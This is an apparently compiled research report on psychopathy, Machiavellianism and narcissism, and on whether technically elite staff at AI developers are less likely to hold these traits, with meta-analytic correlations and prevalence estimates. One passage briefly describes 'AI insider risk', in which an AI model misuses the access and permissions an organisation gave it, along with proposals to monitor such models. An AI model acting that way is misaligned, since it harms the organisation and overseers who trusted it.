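# Dark triad traits among technical elites and what they imply for insider risk at AI developers

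## What are the dark triad traits, and who counts as a malicious insider?

The dark triad consists of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, three personality traits that share a disregard for other people's interests. Psychologists treat them as matters of degree, and nearly everyone has each trait to some extent. Most of the research is on ordinary people, especially students, whose scores are subclinical, meaning that they may be raised but are below the threshold for diagnosing a disorder.

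The traits matter for AI because fairly few companies build the most capable systems, and some of their employees can access the trained models, change the security controls around them, or influence decisions about what to build next. A common view is that people who are both malicious and skilled enough to get such a job are very rare. No published study seems to have measured the dark triad in the staff or leaders of an AI developer, so evidence for or against this view has to come from other groups.

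### Where the three traits come from

Psychopathy is the oldest of the three ideas. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the classic clinical description in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). His patients seemed charming and sane, but they lied and exploited others without remorse. Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist who studied prisoners, later turned the description into a scored checklist. The word now covers callousness, lack of guilt and manipulation, often together with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Users of Hare's checklist divide these features into Factor 1, interpersonal and emotional coldness, and Factor 2, an impulsive, antisocial way of life. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other. The distinction matters for AI developers because doctorates in machine learning are not often completed by impulsive people with criminal records.

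Machiavellianism is a cynical view of people combined with a readiness to manipulate them strategically for one's own ends. The concept came from social psychology rather than from work with patients. Richard Christie, a social psychologist, took statements from Machiavelli's books and asked people how much they agreed. He and his colleague Florence Geis reported in 1970 that people differed reliably in their answers, and that those who agreed more also behaved more coldly and manipulatively, both in the laboratory and outside it.

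The trait of narcissism derives from a psychiatric diagnosis, narcissistic personality disorder. In 1979 Robert Raskin and Calvin Hall wrote a questionnaire to measure its milder, everyday form, which includes grandiosity, entitlement, dominance and a sense of superiority.

The grouping dates from 2002. Some researchers suspected at the time that the three traits were really one, at least in ordinary people. Paulhus and Williams (2002), in *The Dark Triad of personality*, tested this by giving 245 psychology undergraduates a standard questionnaire for each trait and correlating the scores. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Of 100 students who score in the top half on narcissism, about 50 would also score in the top half on psychopathy if the two traits were unrelated. That number would rise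 to about 58 at r = .25 and about 67 at r = .50, assuming bell-shaped scores.

Paulhus and Williams found correlations of .25 to .50 between the three traits. Because noise in questionnaires weakens correlations, they also corrected the highest one, between psychopathy and narcissism, for the unreliability of the two scales. This raised it from .50 to .61, still well below 1. They concluded that the traits overlap but are distinct. Of the five broad dimensions that personality psychologists commonly use, only agreeableness correlated with all three traits, negatively in each case.

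Students high in psychopathy reported little anxiety. Those high in narcissism overrated their own intelligence, but those high in Machiavellianism did not. Later experiments, summarised in Paulhus Lab's *Dark Personalities*, found that narcissists became aggressive after an insult to the ego and psychopaths after a physical threat, while neither provoked Machiavellians. A security team therefore faces rather different problems from a narcissist who feels denied credit by colleagues and a Machiavellian who has noticed an unguarded system.

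Researchers have since added other traits to the list, and the wider family is called "dark traits". The most prominent addition is sadism, which Paulhus Lab describes as combining the same callous core with an appetite for hurting others. Another is spitefulness, a willingness to suffer a loss in order to harm someone else.

Since almost all of these traits correlate with one another, the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed in 2018 that they share a single underlying tendency, called the Dark Factor, or D. They modelled it on general mental ability, which different intelligence tests measure in common. D is the tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense while holding beliefs that justify doing so. The definition covers people who merely accept harm to others as well as people who want it. Because of the justifying beliefs, people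 high in D may sincerely think they are in the right. D covers psychopathy and sadism almost completely but narcissism only in part, presumably because some aspects of narcissism, such as confidence and wanting to lead, harm nobody.

### How psychologists measure them

| Instrument | What it measures | Format | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) | Psychopathy | A trained assessor rates 20 items after an interview and a reading of the person's records | "Lack of remorse or guilt" |
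| MACH-IV | Machiavellianism | 20 statements; the respondent agrees or disagrees | "It is wise to flatter important people" |
| Narcissistic Personality Inventory | Narcissism | 40 pairs of statements; the respondent picks one from each pair | Being a special person, or being no better or worse than most |
| Short Dark Triad | All three traits | 27 statements, nine for each trait | "People see me as a natural leader" (narcissism) |
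| D16 | Dark Factor | 16 statements; the respondent agrees or disagrees | Willingness to take a punch if a disliked person would get two |

Paulhus and Williams call the PCL-R the gold standard for measuring psychopathy. The assessor scores each item 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40 points. North American researchers usually call someone a "psychopath" at 30 points or more, while many European researchers use 25. Someone who scores 27 is therefore a psychopath under the lower cutoff but not the higher one, and differs little from someone who scores 24. Other such labels also apply to the upper end of a continuous scale, above a partly arbitrary cutoff, and estimates of how common psychopaths are depend on which cutoff is used.

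A more specific drawback for studying insiders is that only eight of the checklist's 20 items belong to Factor 1. A person with no conscience who charms and deceives everyone, but has never been impulsive or in trouble with the law, could therefore score at most 16 points, far below any cut-off in use. Few people are that extreme, because the two factors correlate. Still, AI developers have most reason to worry about people who are cold and disciplined, whereas Hare developed the checklist on prisoners, who have extensive records and usually a history of antisocial behavior.

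Self-report scales avoid this problem. They are cheap and don't require a criminal record, and much of what psychologists know about dark traits in the workplace comes from them. But they rely on honest answers from people whose defining features include dishonesty. This weakness is most serious when respondents have something at stake, as in hiring. In an anonymous survey, a manipulative person has little reason to lie, and the answers are informative. Paulhus Lab reports that friends and room-mates confirmed much of the misbehaviour that people high in subclinical psychopathy admitted to, and that such people also cheated more in academic settings.

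Self-reports also depend on how well respondents know themselves. Cleckley thought that psychopaths were unable to see themselves as others saw them. Later studies point to at least partial insight, but narcissism almost by definition involves a flattering view of oneself, and a respondent who believes that other people really are inferior will not see that belief as a fault. On balance, self-reports probably understate the traits, although a few respondents overstate them by choosing the most outrageous answers as a joke. Nobody has a good measure of the net error among highly intelligent people, who may be better than most at guessing what a question is for.

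Peter Muris and colleagues pooled the existing studies in *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017) and found the three dark triad traits substantially intercorrelated. They questioned whether the traits are distinct enough to deserve separate names, and judged current measurement too simple to capture the malevolent sides of personality. Most of the studies asked people to describe themselves at a single point in time. Muris and colleagues recommended also asking other informants and following people over time.

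The boundary between Machiavellianism and psychopathy is the weakest. In theory the two should differ in self-control, since the Machiavellian plans patiently and the psychopath acts on impulse. But Paulhus and Williams found that both traits correlated negatively with conscientiousness, the trait of being organised and self-disciplined, and the correlation was if anything stronger for Machiavellianism (r = −.34, against −.24 for psychopathy). So many people who score high on the Machiavellianism scale are merely cynical and disorganised, not the careful schemers it is meant to identify. A finding that "Machiavellians" do badly at something, or seldom get far in an organisation, may therefore be weak evidence about careful schemers. Because the traits overlap, adding up the shares of people high in each one would also count some people more than once.

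### Insiders, malicious and otherwise

The dark triad is a set of dispositions, whereas "malicious insider" describes what somebody does. Security writers define "insider" differently. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security, uses the word only for a person who abuses an organisation's trust in ways that could do harm, so an honest employee is not an insider. In official US usage, an insider is anyone with authorised access, and the threat is that they will use it to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly" (National Insider Threat Task Force, 2012).

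This report uses the American sense of "insider" because we need a word for everyone with access before we can ask how many would abuse it. An insider is someone an organisation has trusted with access to its systems, information, premises or decisions. A malicious insider deliberately uses that access to cause harm, or to gain at the expense of the organisation or the public.

This definition excludes the engineer who carelessly uploads a secret file, though official insider-risk programmes are also concerned with such people. It includes employees who spy for a foreign state, even if they started under pressure. Martin and Mercer think insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power have the greatest potential for harm. A chief executive who uses control over a powerful AI system for private ends is also a malicious insider, even if no security rule forbids it, because access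 to decisions counts as insider access. Employees who leak documents out of conscience are harder to classify, because they deliberately harm their employer's interests but may be serving the public's. People will disagree about the label from one leak to the next.

Dark triad traits are at most a risk factor for becoming a malicious insider. Many people with high scores never steal or sabotage anything, and people with ordinary scores have betrayed their employers because of debt, grievance, ideology or fear.

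In newer usage, "AI insider risk" can also mean the risk that an AI model will misuse the access and permissions an organisation has given it. Martin and Mercer extend their definition to AI by replacing "person" with "entity". Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) urge the US government to monitor AI models in sensitive roles much as it monitors cleared staff, in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. From here on, "insider" always means a human.

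### The rarity assumption

The rarity assumption is the belief that malice and high technical capability so seldom occur in one person that an AI developer need hardly plan for it. It bundles together three claims, each of which could be true or false without the others:

- **Clever people are seldom malicious.** Perhaps intelligence and dark traits exclude each other to some degree, or people with good prospects have less cause for malice.
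- **Selection keeps malicious people out.** Years of study, references, interviews and colleagues' judgement might filter out those who are clever and malicious. One finding already tells against leaning on this too hard: according to Martin and Mercer, most known human insiders turned after they had joined, and deliberate infiltration is less common. (The traits may well have been there from the start, since personality changes slowly. What came later was the propensity to do harm.)
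- **Those who get in seldom act.** A callous person with a large salary, interesting work and a real chance of prison may behave well for an entire career.

In *Enlightenment now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2018) multiplies a series of fractions to reason about terrorism with cyber or biological weapons. He starts with the proportion of people who want to commit mass murder, then takes the fraction of them competent to make such a weapon, the "sliver of that sliver" whose schemes succeed, and the still smaller fraction who cause a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Multiplying a few small fractions together gives a tiny number.

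The method is sound, but each fraction has to fit the group in question. Pinker starts with the whole population, where requiring competence rules out most people. An AI developer's employees were hired for their competence, so requiring it rules out hardly anyone when the harm calls for the skills of the job.

Dario Amodei, the head of an AI developer, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the ability and the motive to do harm "may even be negatively correlated". His example is biological attack. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a stable and disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person would need pure malice, intense grievance or instability to want to kill huge numbers of people for no personal benefit. Amodei says that people with both the ability and the motive exist, but are rare.

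He does not find this reassuring, because he expects AI to give the biologist's skill to people who have the motive but lack the ability. He also addresses the awkward fact that many terrorists are relatively well educated. He points out that if an attack demands high ability, those who succeed will have it almost by definition, even if ability and motive are negatively correlated overall.

How much a negative correlation between malice and ability protects an employer depends on the base rate, the share of a group that has some property before anything is known about a particular individual. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 people are malicious by some agreed definition, a base rate of 2 per cent, and that malice and ability correlate at −.10. If both follow a bell curve and an employer hires only from the top 2 per cent in ability, about 10 in every 1,000 of that top group are malicious.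 These numbers are invented, and a stronger correlation would lower the share further, but a weak one only about halves the base rate, even with very steep selection on ability.

Amodei's argument also assumes a motive that most malicious insiders would not share. His biologist risks everything and gains nothing, whereas an employee who sells a company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), or secretly arranges for a system to serve his or her own interests, stands to gain a great deal. Having "a lot to lose" is still a deterrent, but the employee would weigh it against that gain. Holding a trusted post is no guarantee of good conduct either. One of Amodei's own examples, Bruce Ivins, who "seems to have orchestrated" the American anthrax attacks of 2001, was a biodefence researcher.

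Other writers agree that dangerous people are few but still worry about them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He argues that a small residual is enough to do so once a technology makes destruction easy. In a recorded talk, *How civilization could destroy itself*, he says that any million people will always include some who would choose to destroy a city if they had the power. For biology he suggests, among other measures, background checks and monitoring for staff in some kinds of laboratory, which are also ways to reduce insider risk. *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), by Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile Torres, surveys real examples of people who wished for the end of humanity or civilisation. It concludes that scholars should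 worry more about such people as technology gives individuals more power.

None of these writers discusses the staff of AI developers, and nobody seems to have defended the rarity assumption in print for that group. The assumption is mostly tacit, so it is hard to say how many people hold it, or how firmly. The printed versions do show that whether it holds depends heavily on the kind of malice one has in mind. People who want to kill millions at the cost of their own lives are surely very rare, in AI companies as elsewhere. A much larger group would put others at serious risk for money, status or control, and would have a justification ready. The dark-trait scales are meant to measure people in this second group.

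## Are highly intelligent people less likely to be psychopathic or Machiavellian?

The claim that clever people are seldom malicious is the easiest to check of the three behind the rarity assumption. Psychologists have been giving the same people intelligence tests and dark-trait questionnaires since the 1960s, and on average the two sets of scores are almost uncorrelated. Psychopathy is associated with slightly lower intelligence, while Machiavellianism and narcissism show no reliable link to it. It is less clear whether these averages hold among the very able people AI developers hire, since few such people have taken part in the research.

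### Evil geniuses and compensators

O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, set out two rival hypotheses. One, the "evil genius" hypothesis, is that more intelligent people have stronger dark triad traits on average. Exploiting others damages relationships, but Paulhus and Williams had suggested that superior intelligence might reduce the resulting harm to the exploiter.

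By contrast, the "compensatory" hypothesis predicts that people with stronger dark traits will be less intelligent on average, because those who lack the ability to succeed by approved means turn to manipulation. Some indirect evidence supported this. People with a history of crime tend to score lower on intelligence tests and higher on dark traits, and the impulsiveness of psychopaths suggests they have trouble thinking through consequences.

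The two mechanisms could also operate at once, in different people, and cancel out. A correlation of zero would therefore still allow for evil geniuses. Malicious people would be as common among the highly intelligent as among everyone else, so an employer who selects for intelligence would hire neither more nor fewer of them than one who ignores it.

The idea of the psychopath as an evil genius goes back to Cleckley, who listed "good intelligence" among his 16 characteristics of the psychopath. Watts, Salekin and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopathy*, recount that independent raters who read Cleckley's 15 case histories judged all but one of the patients to be of above-average or superior intelligence. But Cleckley chose which cases to write up and may have picked the most striking ones, and his patients seem to have been mostly educated and fairly well off. Other psychologists have called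 the supposed link between psychopathy and intelligence "the Hannibal Lecter myth", after the brilliant cannibal in *The Silence of the Lambs*.

### The average correlation

In a meta-analysis, O'Boyle and colleagues pooled earlier results from 48 separate samples with 10,313 people in total, nearly all from the United States or Canada. They excluded prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children, which makes their result more relevant to employees. The average correlations between general mental ability and the three traits ranged from −.05 to .03, and none differed reliably from zero. They concluded that the evidence supported neither hypothesis.

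*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2021) pooled 143 studies, whose participants included prisoners. Intelligence had a correlation of −.075 with psychopathy (152 results, 34,253 people), .024 with Machiavellianism (15 results, 1,901 people) and .025 with narcissism (13 results, 2,634 people). The psychopathy correlation is tiny but clearly below zero, with a margin of error from about −.10 to −.05. Of 100 people in the top half for intelligence, about 48 would also be in the top half for psychopathy, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The true correlation for Machiavellianism could plausibly be between −.02 and .07.

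Other pooled figures are similar. Appendix G of Stanek and Ones's *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023) reports average correlations with intelligence of .01 for Machiavellianism (3,247 people) and .03 for narcissism (8,609 people).

Because the Machiavellianism scales pick up many people who are merely cynical, these results reveal rather little about capable schemers.

A few studies do find a larger link. The psychologist Christopher Kowalski and his colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had used the wrong kind of test. Many tests rely heavily on crystallised intelligence (learned knowledge, such as vocabulary), whereas a schemer would need fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. In their 2018 study of 128 Polish high-school pupils, as PsyPost reported, the more Machiavellian pupils tended to have higher fluid intelligence. Narcissism and psychopathy showed no significant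 link. Kowalski was right to urge caution, because a correlation in a sample of 128 has to reach about .17 to be statistically significant, so the significant ones will tend to be overestimates.

Other research gives some support to Kowalski's result. According to *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* (2024), Stanek and Ones also found a link between Machiavellianism and fluid intelligence. In *Constructs across a hierarchical, dimensional model of psychopathology show differential associations* (2025), a factor made up of dishonesty, deceit and manipulativeness correlated positively with general cognitive ability, while most of the other problem traits correlated negatively. So any link between Machiavellianism and ability is more likely to be positive than negative.

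Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*, found more support for the rarity assumption. They work with Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological tests and studies. In their sample of 701 people, intelligence correlated at −.20 with narcissism, −.24 with sadism and only −.02 with Machiavellianism. They did not measure psychopathy. Chance alone would rarely produce correlations as large as those for narcissism and sadism in a sample of this size, and the researchers say they do not know why their results differ from the meta-analyses, neither of which covered sadism. The results suggest that intelligent people are less likely to enjoy hurting others, but no less likely to coolly use them.

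Nobody seems to have published a correlation between cognitive ability and the Dark Factor (D). The nearest substitute is Honesty-Humility, a trait in a widely used six-part model of personality. Low scorers are manipulative and feel entitled, and Michels reports that low Honesty-Humility overlaps strongly with D. Honesty-Humility is unrelated to cognitive ability, so D probably is too. However, *Dark Factor of Personality*, which proposed D, lists several beliefs that can justify malevolent behaviour, including the belief that other people are stupid and so deserve exploitation. People who have usually been the smartest in their group may find this easier to believe, though that is a guess.

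O'Boyle and colleagues also found that Machiavellianism correlated with mental ability at .079 among students but −.043 among everyone else, a difference that could matter to employers. Selection might explain it. Suppose a university admits applicants who have a good enough combination of ability and good conduct. Unpleasant applicants will then need more ability to get in, so unpleasantness and ability will correlate positively among students even if they are unrelated among applicants. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (Colom and Shih Ma, 2024) reports a pattern consistent with this. Among 299 Spanish university students, higher ability went with lower agreeableness (r = −.24), which is common to all three dark triad traits.

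This explanation is untested, and the difference O'Boyle and colleagues found is small. But the same thing would happen at any company that forgives bad behaviour in its most brilliant candidates, and employees with strong dark triad traits would then be concentrated among its most capable staff.

### Charm, coldness and impulsiveness

The overall figure for psychopathy averages over quite different things. Hare's checklist has two factors, each divided into two facets. Factor 1 has an interpersonal facet (charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation) and an affective one (callousness and lack of guilt). Factor 2 has a lifestyle facet (impulsiveness and irresponsibility) and an antisocial one (a record of bad behaviour, often criminal).

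Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, pooled 94 studies of 46,784 people, including prisoners and children, and calculated how intelligence correlated with each part of psychopathy.

| Part of psychopathy | Correlation with intelligence | Reliably different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy as a whole | −.07 | Yes |
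| Factor 1 | .01 | No |
| Interpersonal facet | .14 | Barely |
| Affective facet | −.16 | Yes |
| Factor 2 | −.09 | Yes |
| Lifestyle facet | −.05 | No |
| Antisocial facet | −.12 | No |

Of the two factors of psychopathy, only Factor 2 is negatively linked to intelligence. Michels found the same, and suggests that crime, impulsiveness and aggression account for the link, because all three go with lower intelligence. Few impulsive people earn a doctorate and apply to an AI developer, so choosing the more intelligent applicants screens out few psychopathic people who would otherwise have been hired.

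Manipulative charm, the interpersonal facet, seems to be unrelated to intelligence. Michels found no relation between the two, and the facet correlated at −.03 with verbal scores and .05 with non-verbal ones. Its correlation with full intelligence tests was .14, but that figure comes from a handful of studies and is barely statistically significant. It is also surprising, because full tests combine verbal and non-verbal parts.

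The assumption that psychopathic traits are rare among highly intelligent people has some support in the case of callousness. Factor 1 as a whole has a correlation of about zero with intelligence, but its affective facet, which covers callousness, correlates negatively, and other researchers have found the same. *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020) used a study of boys from a working-class area of London who took intelligence tests at the age of eight. Forty years later, interviewers rated 292 of them for psychopathy. The men who had scored lower as boys were somewhat more callous and antisocial, while charm and manipulation showed no link with childhood scores. Because the tests came first, later crime, drug use or prison cannot have caused the low scores. In *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence,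 and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* (2019), the affective facet was the only one of the four that correlated with intelligence, and the link was again weak and negative.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to graduates. Watts and colleagues gave several ability tests to 1,257 American undergraduates and found a weaker link in the same direction, with correlations between coldheartedness and test scores ranging from −.02 to −.11. Callous people also tend to be impulsive, so impulsiveness may explain some of the apparent link between callousness and lower ability.

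Two further results from Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that the link is even weaker among technical staff. The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −.19 in samples of women but only −.03 in samples of men, who make up most of the technical workforce. It was also weaker for non-verbal ability (−.05), which presumably matters more to employers of engineers, than for verbal ability (−.12). However, the results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, and differences in sex, age, test and type of sample accounted for only some of the variation, so the average may be a poor guide to any particular group.

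### Emotional intelligence

Standard intelligence tests don't measure how well someone understands other people's feelings, which a manipulator presumably needs to do. Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise and manage one's own and other people's emotions. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, pooled 38 studies and corrected for measurement error. Emotional intelligence correlated at −.29 with Machiavellianism and −.17 with psychopathy, and was unrelated to narcissism (.02). People high in Machiavellianism therefore do worse on emotional intelligence than on any ordinary intelligence test, even though they are supposed to be expert at handling others.

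Many of these studies used questionnaires on which people rate their own emotional skills. Such ratings overlap heavily with having a pleasant personality, so a negative correlation with dark traits may partly reflect the fact that these traits are unpleasant. Miao and colleagues therefore looked separately at tests with right and wrong answers and found correlations that were, if anything, slightly stronger (−.31 for Machiavellianism and −.21 for psychopathy).

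Even so, it isn't clear that Machiavellians are bad at reading people. Emotional intelligence includes managing feelings as well as detecting them. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (2025) looked at cognitive empathy, the narrower skill of working out what somebody else feels, and found a pooled correlation of only −.09 for Machiavellianism, against −.23 for psychopathy. The 2025 study that linked manipulativeness to general ability also linked manipulativeness to better social understanding. Watts and colleagues found that psychopathic undergraduates rated themselves low on emotional intelligence overall, but among the men the correlations were close to zero.

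A real deficit would handicap an insider who needs to talk colleagues into granting access much more than one who already has access and works alone.

### Does intelligence restrain psychopathic people?

Even if intelligent people have dark traits to about the same degree as others, they might behave better. In the 1980s, the psychologist Heilbrun proposed that intelligence makes psychopathic people less likely to behave antisocially, and especially to commit violent crimes. The idea is that an intelligent psychopath can foresee the consequences of an assault and has other ways to get what he wants.

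Watts and colleagues tested whether intelligence changes the link between psychopathic traits and misbehaviour, using their undergraduates' own reports of misbehaviour and trouble with the law. Most of the combinations of measures they tried showed no effect. In a few, the link was weaker among more intelligent students, but these effects typically explained less than 1 per cent of the differences between students. With one scale, the link was stronger among more intelligent students. Earlier results also conflict. In one group of sex offenders, the more intelligent psychopathic men were less likely to reoffend, but among some young offenders, psychopathic individuals with a high IQ were more likely to reoffend.

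A more basic difficulty is that arrests and reconvictions count only people who get caught. Researchers following Heilbrun have suggested that intelligence may simply help psychopathic people avoid detection. If more intelligent psychopaths were found to have cleaner records, it could be because they offend less or because they are caught less often, and an employer would want to know which.

### A much larger correlation, mostly from prisons

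One result points to a far stronger negative link than the rest. Michels requested the original data from 90 studies of psychopathy and intelligence, and seven teams sent it. The samples came mostly from prisons and similar institutions and included 966 people in all, with an average score of 25 out of 40 on Hare's psychopathy checklist and an average IQ of 93. Most of the samples individually gave a correlation of about −.10, but the correlation was −.32 when Michels pooled all 966 people.

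Michels suggests that range restriction could explain the gap. A correlation shrinks when a sample covers only part of the range of scores. If everybody in a prison unit scores between 25 and 32 on the checklist, any link with intelligence is hard to detect. Pooling the samples restores the range. If so, −.32 is closer to the truth, and the meta-analyses understate the link because they average over hundreds of restricted samples.

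But the restriction would have to be extreme. By the standard correction formula, a correlation of −.32 would shrink to −.10 only in a sample with less than a third of the pooled spread in psychopathy scores. The pooled standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 8 points on the checklist, so the individual samples would need a standard deviation of about 2.4. It would be strange for offenders to be that much alike. Watts and colleagues also corrected their undergraduate results for range restriction. One correction, which used the psychopathy scores of a group of offenders because they were generally more spread out than the students', made no significant difference.

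A simpler explanation is that the seven samples differed in both respects. If one institution holds very psychopathic, poorly educated men and another holds less psychopathic men with more schooling, pooling them produces a negative correlation even if the two traits are unrelated within each institution. Relationships within the samples can account for no more than about −.10 of the pooled correlation, so the rest must come from differences between the samples' averages. Some of those differences may be artificial, because the teams used different tests and Michels had to convert some scores to a common scale. Michels also regards the full meta-analysis as more credible than the seven datasets.

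Kowalski also questioned low scores in general, suggesting that psychopathic people may put less thought and effort into intelligence tests. A prisoner with nothing to gain from a test has little reason to try hard.

We can't learn much about very able people from any of these samples. If IQs in the pooled data follow a bell curve, only about three of the 966 people would have scored 130 or more. Michels found no sign that the relationship bends at any point, but three people are too few to show whether it does at high IQs. O'Boyle and colleagues speculated that moderate callousness and self-promotion might go with above-average intelligence, and very high or very low amounts with lower intelligence. Their collection included a study of gifted adolescents and one of medical students, but these are weak evidence about research scientists.

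Answering this question would require comparing an AI developer's staff with the general population. Testing only the staff would not be enough because nearly all of them are highly able, so range restriction would push the correlation between ability and psychopathy among them towards zero, whether or not selection for ability had kept psychopathic people out.

### What the correlations mean for very intelligent people

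Without such a comparison, the best available method is to take a correlation from the general research and work out what it implies for highly intelligent people. This calculation assumes that psychopathy and intelligence both follow a bell curve, so about 2.3 per cent of people score at least two standard deviations above average in psychopathy. This cutoff is arbitrary and much looser than a diagnosis, but it is adequate for comparing groups. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average.

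If intelligence and psychopathy correlate at r, people with an IQ of 130 have an average psychopathy score 2 × r standard deviations from the general average, and the standard deviation of their scores is √(1 − r²) times the general one. With r = −.075, their average is 0.15 standard deviations below the general average. A cutoff two standard deviations above the general average is then 2.16 of the group's own standard deviations above its average, and about 1.6 per cent of the group exceed it. With r = −.32, the group's average is 0.64 standard deviations below the general average, the cutoff is 2.79 of the group's standard deviations above its average, and only about 0.3 per cent exceed it.

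| Correlation with intelligence | Where it comes from | Share of people with an IQ of 130 who are above the cutoff for the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No link at all | 2.3% |
| −.03 | Psychopathy in men (Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues) | 2.0% |
| −.075 | Psychopathy, all studies (Michels) | 1.6% |
| −.16 | Affective facet of psychopathy (Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues) | 0.9% |
| −.24 | Sadism (Erceg and colleagues) | 0.5% |
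| −.32 | Psychopathy, seven pooled samples (Michels) | 0.3% |

Small correlations matter more at the extremes than in the middle. A correlation of −.075 between psychopathy and intelligence makes high scorers on psychopathy about a third rarer among people with an IQ of 130 than in the general population. Michels describes the link as probably too small to be of practical significance, which is right for most purposes. A correlation of −.32 would make high scorers almost nine-tenths rarer, which would largely justify the rarity assumption for psychopathy.

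For technical staff, 1.6 per cent is a much better estimate than 0.3 per cent. The lower figure depends on samples made up mostly of offenders, whose psychopathy scores owe a lot to impulsiveness and crime, and it probably reflects differences between institutions more than differences between people. The link between intelligence and psychopathy is weaker outside institutions. O'Boyle and colleagues, who excluded prisoners, found no correlation stronger than −.05. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that the correlation between Factor 2 and non-verbal ability was −.24 in clinical samples, −.13 in prisons and similar places, and .03 in the community.

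The estimate could be too high or too low. Noise in the tests weakens correlations, and correcting for a typical amount of it would bring the share down to about 1.4 per cent. Someone worried mainly about callousness, rather than psychopathy as a whole, could reasonably use 0.9 per cent. But employers select for skills and qualifications, which are only imperfectly correlated with IQ, so many technical staff will have an IQ below 130. The closer their IQs are to average, the closer the share gets to 2.3 per cent. A share between 1 and 2 per cent seems reasonable if the link between IQ and psychopathy is the same at the top of the IQ range as elsewhere.

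Highly intelligent people are no less likely to be Machiavellian. Michels's correlation of .024 implies that about 2.5 per cent of people with an IQ of 130 would score above the cutoff, slightly more than in the general population, but the true correlation could just as easily be zero.

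## How common are these traits in the population and among technical staff?

Roughly 1 to 5 per cent of adults count as psychopaths, depending mainly on the test and the cutoff. The 2.3 per cent used above to compare people of different intelligence falls within that range, although it comes from a statistical convention rather than a survey. Technical students and IT workers seem to have dark traits to about the same degree as everyone else, or slightly more, possibly because more of them are men. But there is much less evidence on technical people than on the general population, and little of it covers people as carefully selected as the staff of an AI developer.

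### Psychopathy among ordinary adults

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies of adults outside prisons and clinics, covering 16 samples and 11,497 people, and estimated that 4.5 per cent of such adults are psychopaths. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent, far more variation than chance would produce, so the average depends a good deal on the kinds of study included.

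| Group | Estimated share of psychopaths | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Samples tested with the PCL-R or its short version | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Samples tested with other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Workers in certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
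| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

The 1.2 per cent from Hare's checklist is barely a quarter of the overall figure. One reason is that a person can hardly reach 30 points without a history of impulsiveness or crime, which few people outside prison have. (In the checklist's North American reference samples, 15.7 per cent of male prisoners and 10.3 per cent of female prisoners pass the same cutoff.)

Questionnaires have no such requirement, and researchers chose their own cutoffs, some of them lenient. In two of the student samples, people counted as psychopaths if they scored 3 or more on at least half of 16 statements, where 3 on the four-point scale means only mild agreement. Other teams used the two-standard-deviation cutoff, which gives 2.3 per cent by definition, so a result near 2 per cent shows little more than that the sample resembles the reference group.

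For insider risk, the checklist figure is probably too low, because the checklist misses people who are cold but disciplined. The figure also comes from fewer than 2,000 people. One of the samples, of 224 Canadian men, excluded anyone with antisocial personality disorder, whose criteria many psychopaths would meet. The questionnaire figure of 5.4 per cent is probably too high, because it includes people who are only somewhat selfish. The intervals around the two figures overlap, so the size of the gap between the figures is uncertain.

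In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) gave 682 people a long personality questionnaire and counted psychopaths under six definitions. All six gave low rates. Each definition required a combination of several traits, all at least one standard deviation from the average, and few people meet such a requirement whichever traits are chosen. The measured rate may therefore depend less on which theory of psychopathy is used than on how strict the definition is.

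### The 12.9 per cent figure for organisations

The highest estimate is the weakest of the set, though it looks the most relevant to employers. It rests on three samples totalling 668 people: 203 American managers and executives, 261 Australian purchasing and supply professionals, and 204 employees of an Australian advertising agency. Each sample took a different test. The cutoff for the purchasing professionals was only one and a half standard deviations above the norm, which nearly 7 per cent of a reference group with normally distributed scores would pass. Sanz-García and colleagues advise caution. The true figure for such workplaces could be anywhere from 3 to 25 per cent, and none of the three groups did technical work.

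The figure for students, 8.1 per cent, comes from seven samples that all used questionnaires, whereas in four of the six community samples an assessor made the judgement. Much of the apparent gap between students and the community could therefore be due to the type of test. When Sanz-García and colleagues analysed both factors together, the type of sample was still significant and the type of test narrowly was not, but 16 samples are too few to separate the two effects with any confidence.

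### Narcissism, Machiavellianism and the Dark Factor

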